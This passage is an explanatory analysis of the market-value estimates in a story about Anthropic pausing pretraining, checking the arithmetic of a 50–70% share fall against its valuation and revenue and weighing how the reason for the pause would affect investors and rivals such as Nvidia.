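Both figures are conjectures, and neither writer showed how to derive them. The story's numbers also don't quite agree with each other. A 50–70% fall from Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion would be a loss of $190–266 billion. Neither figure is an estimate of what a six-week training delay costs. The rise on 30 November doesn't refute them, because investors expected Anthropic to resume pretraining soon.

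An indefinite pause would threaten the growth that investors are paying for. The offer price valued Anthropic at more than 18 times its October revenue run-rate of $81 billion, which makes sense only if investors expect revenue to keep rising quickly. A 50–70% fall from that price would now erase $750 billion to $1.05 trillion, several times the loss in the story.

How far the shares fell would also depend on the reason for the pause. If Anthropic had found a problem only in its own models, investors could move their money to its competitors. If it published convincing evidence that every company's next model would be dangerous, investors might expect governments to stop the competitors too. In the story, some of the damage spreads beyond Anthropic, with the chipmaker Nvidia losing 8.3% of its value in two days.
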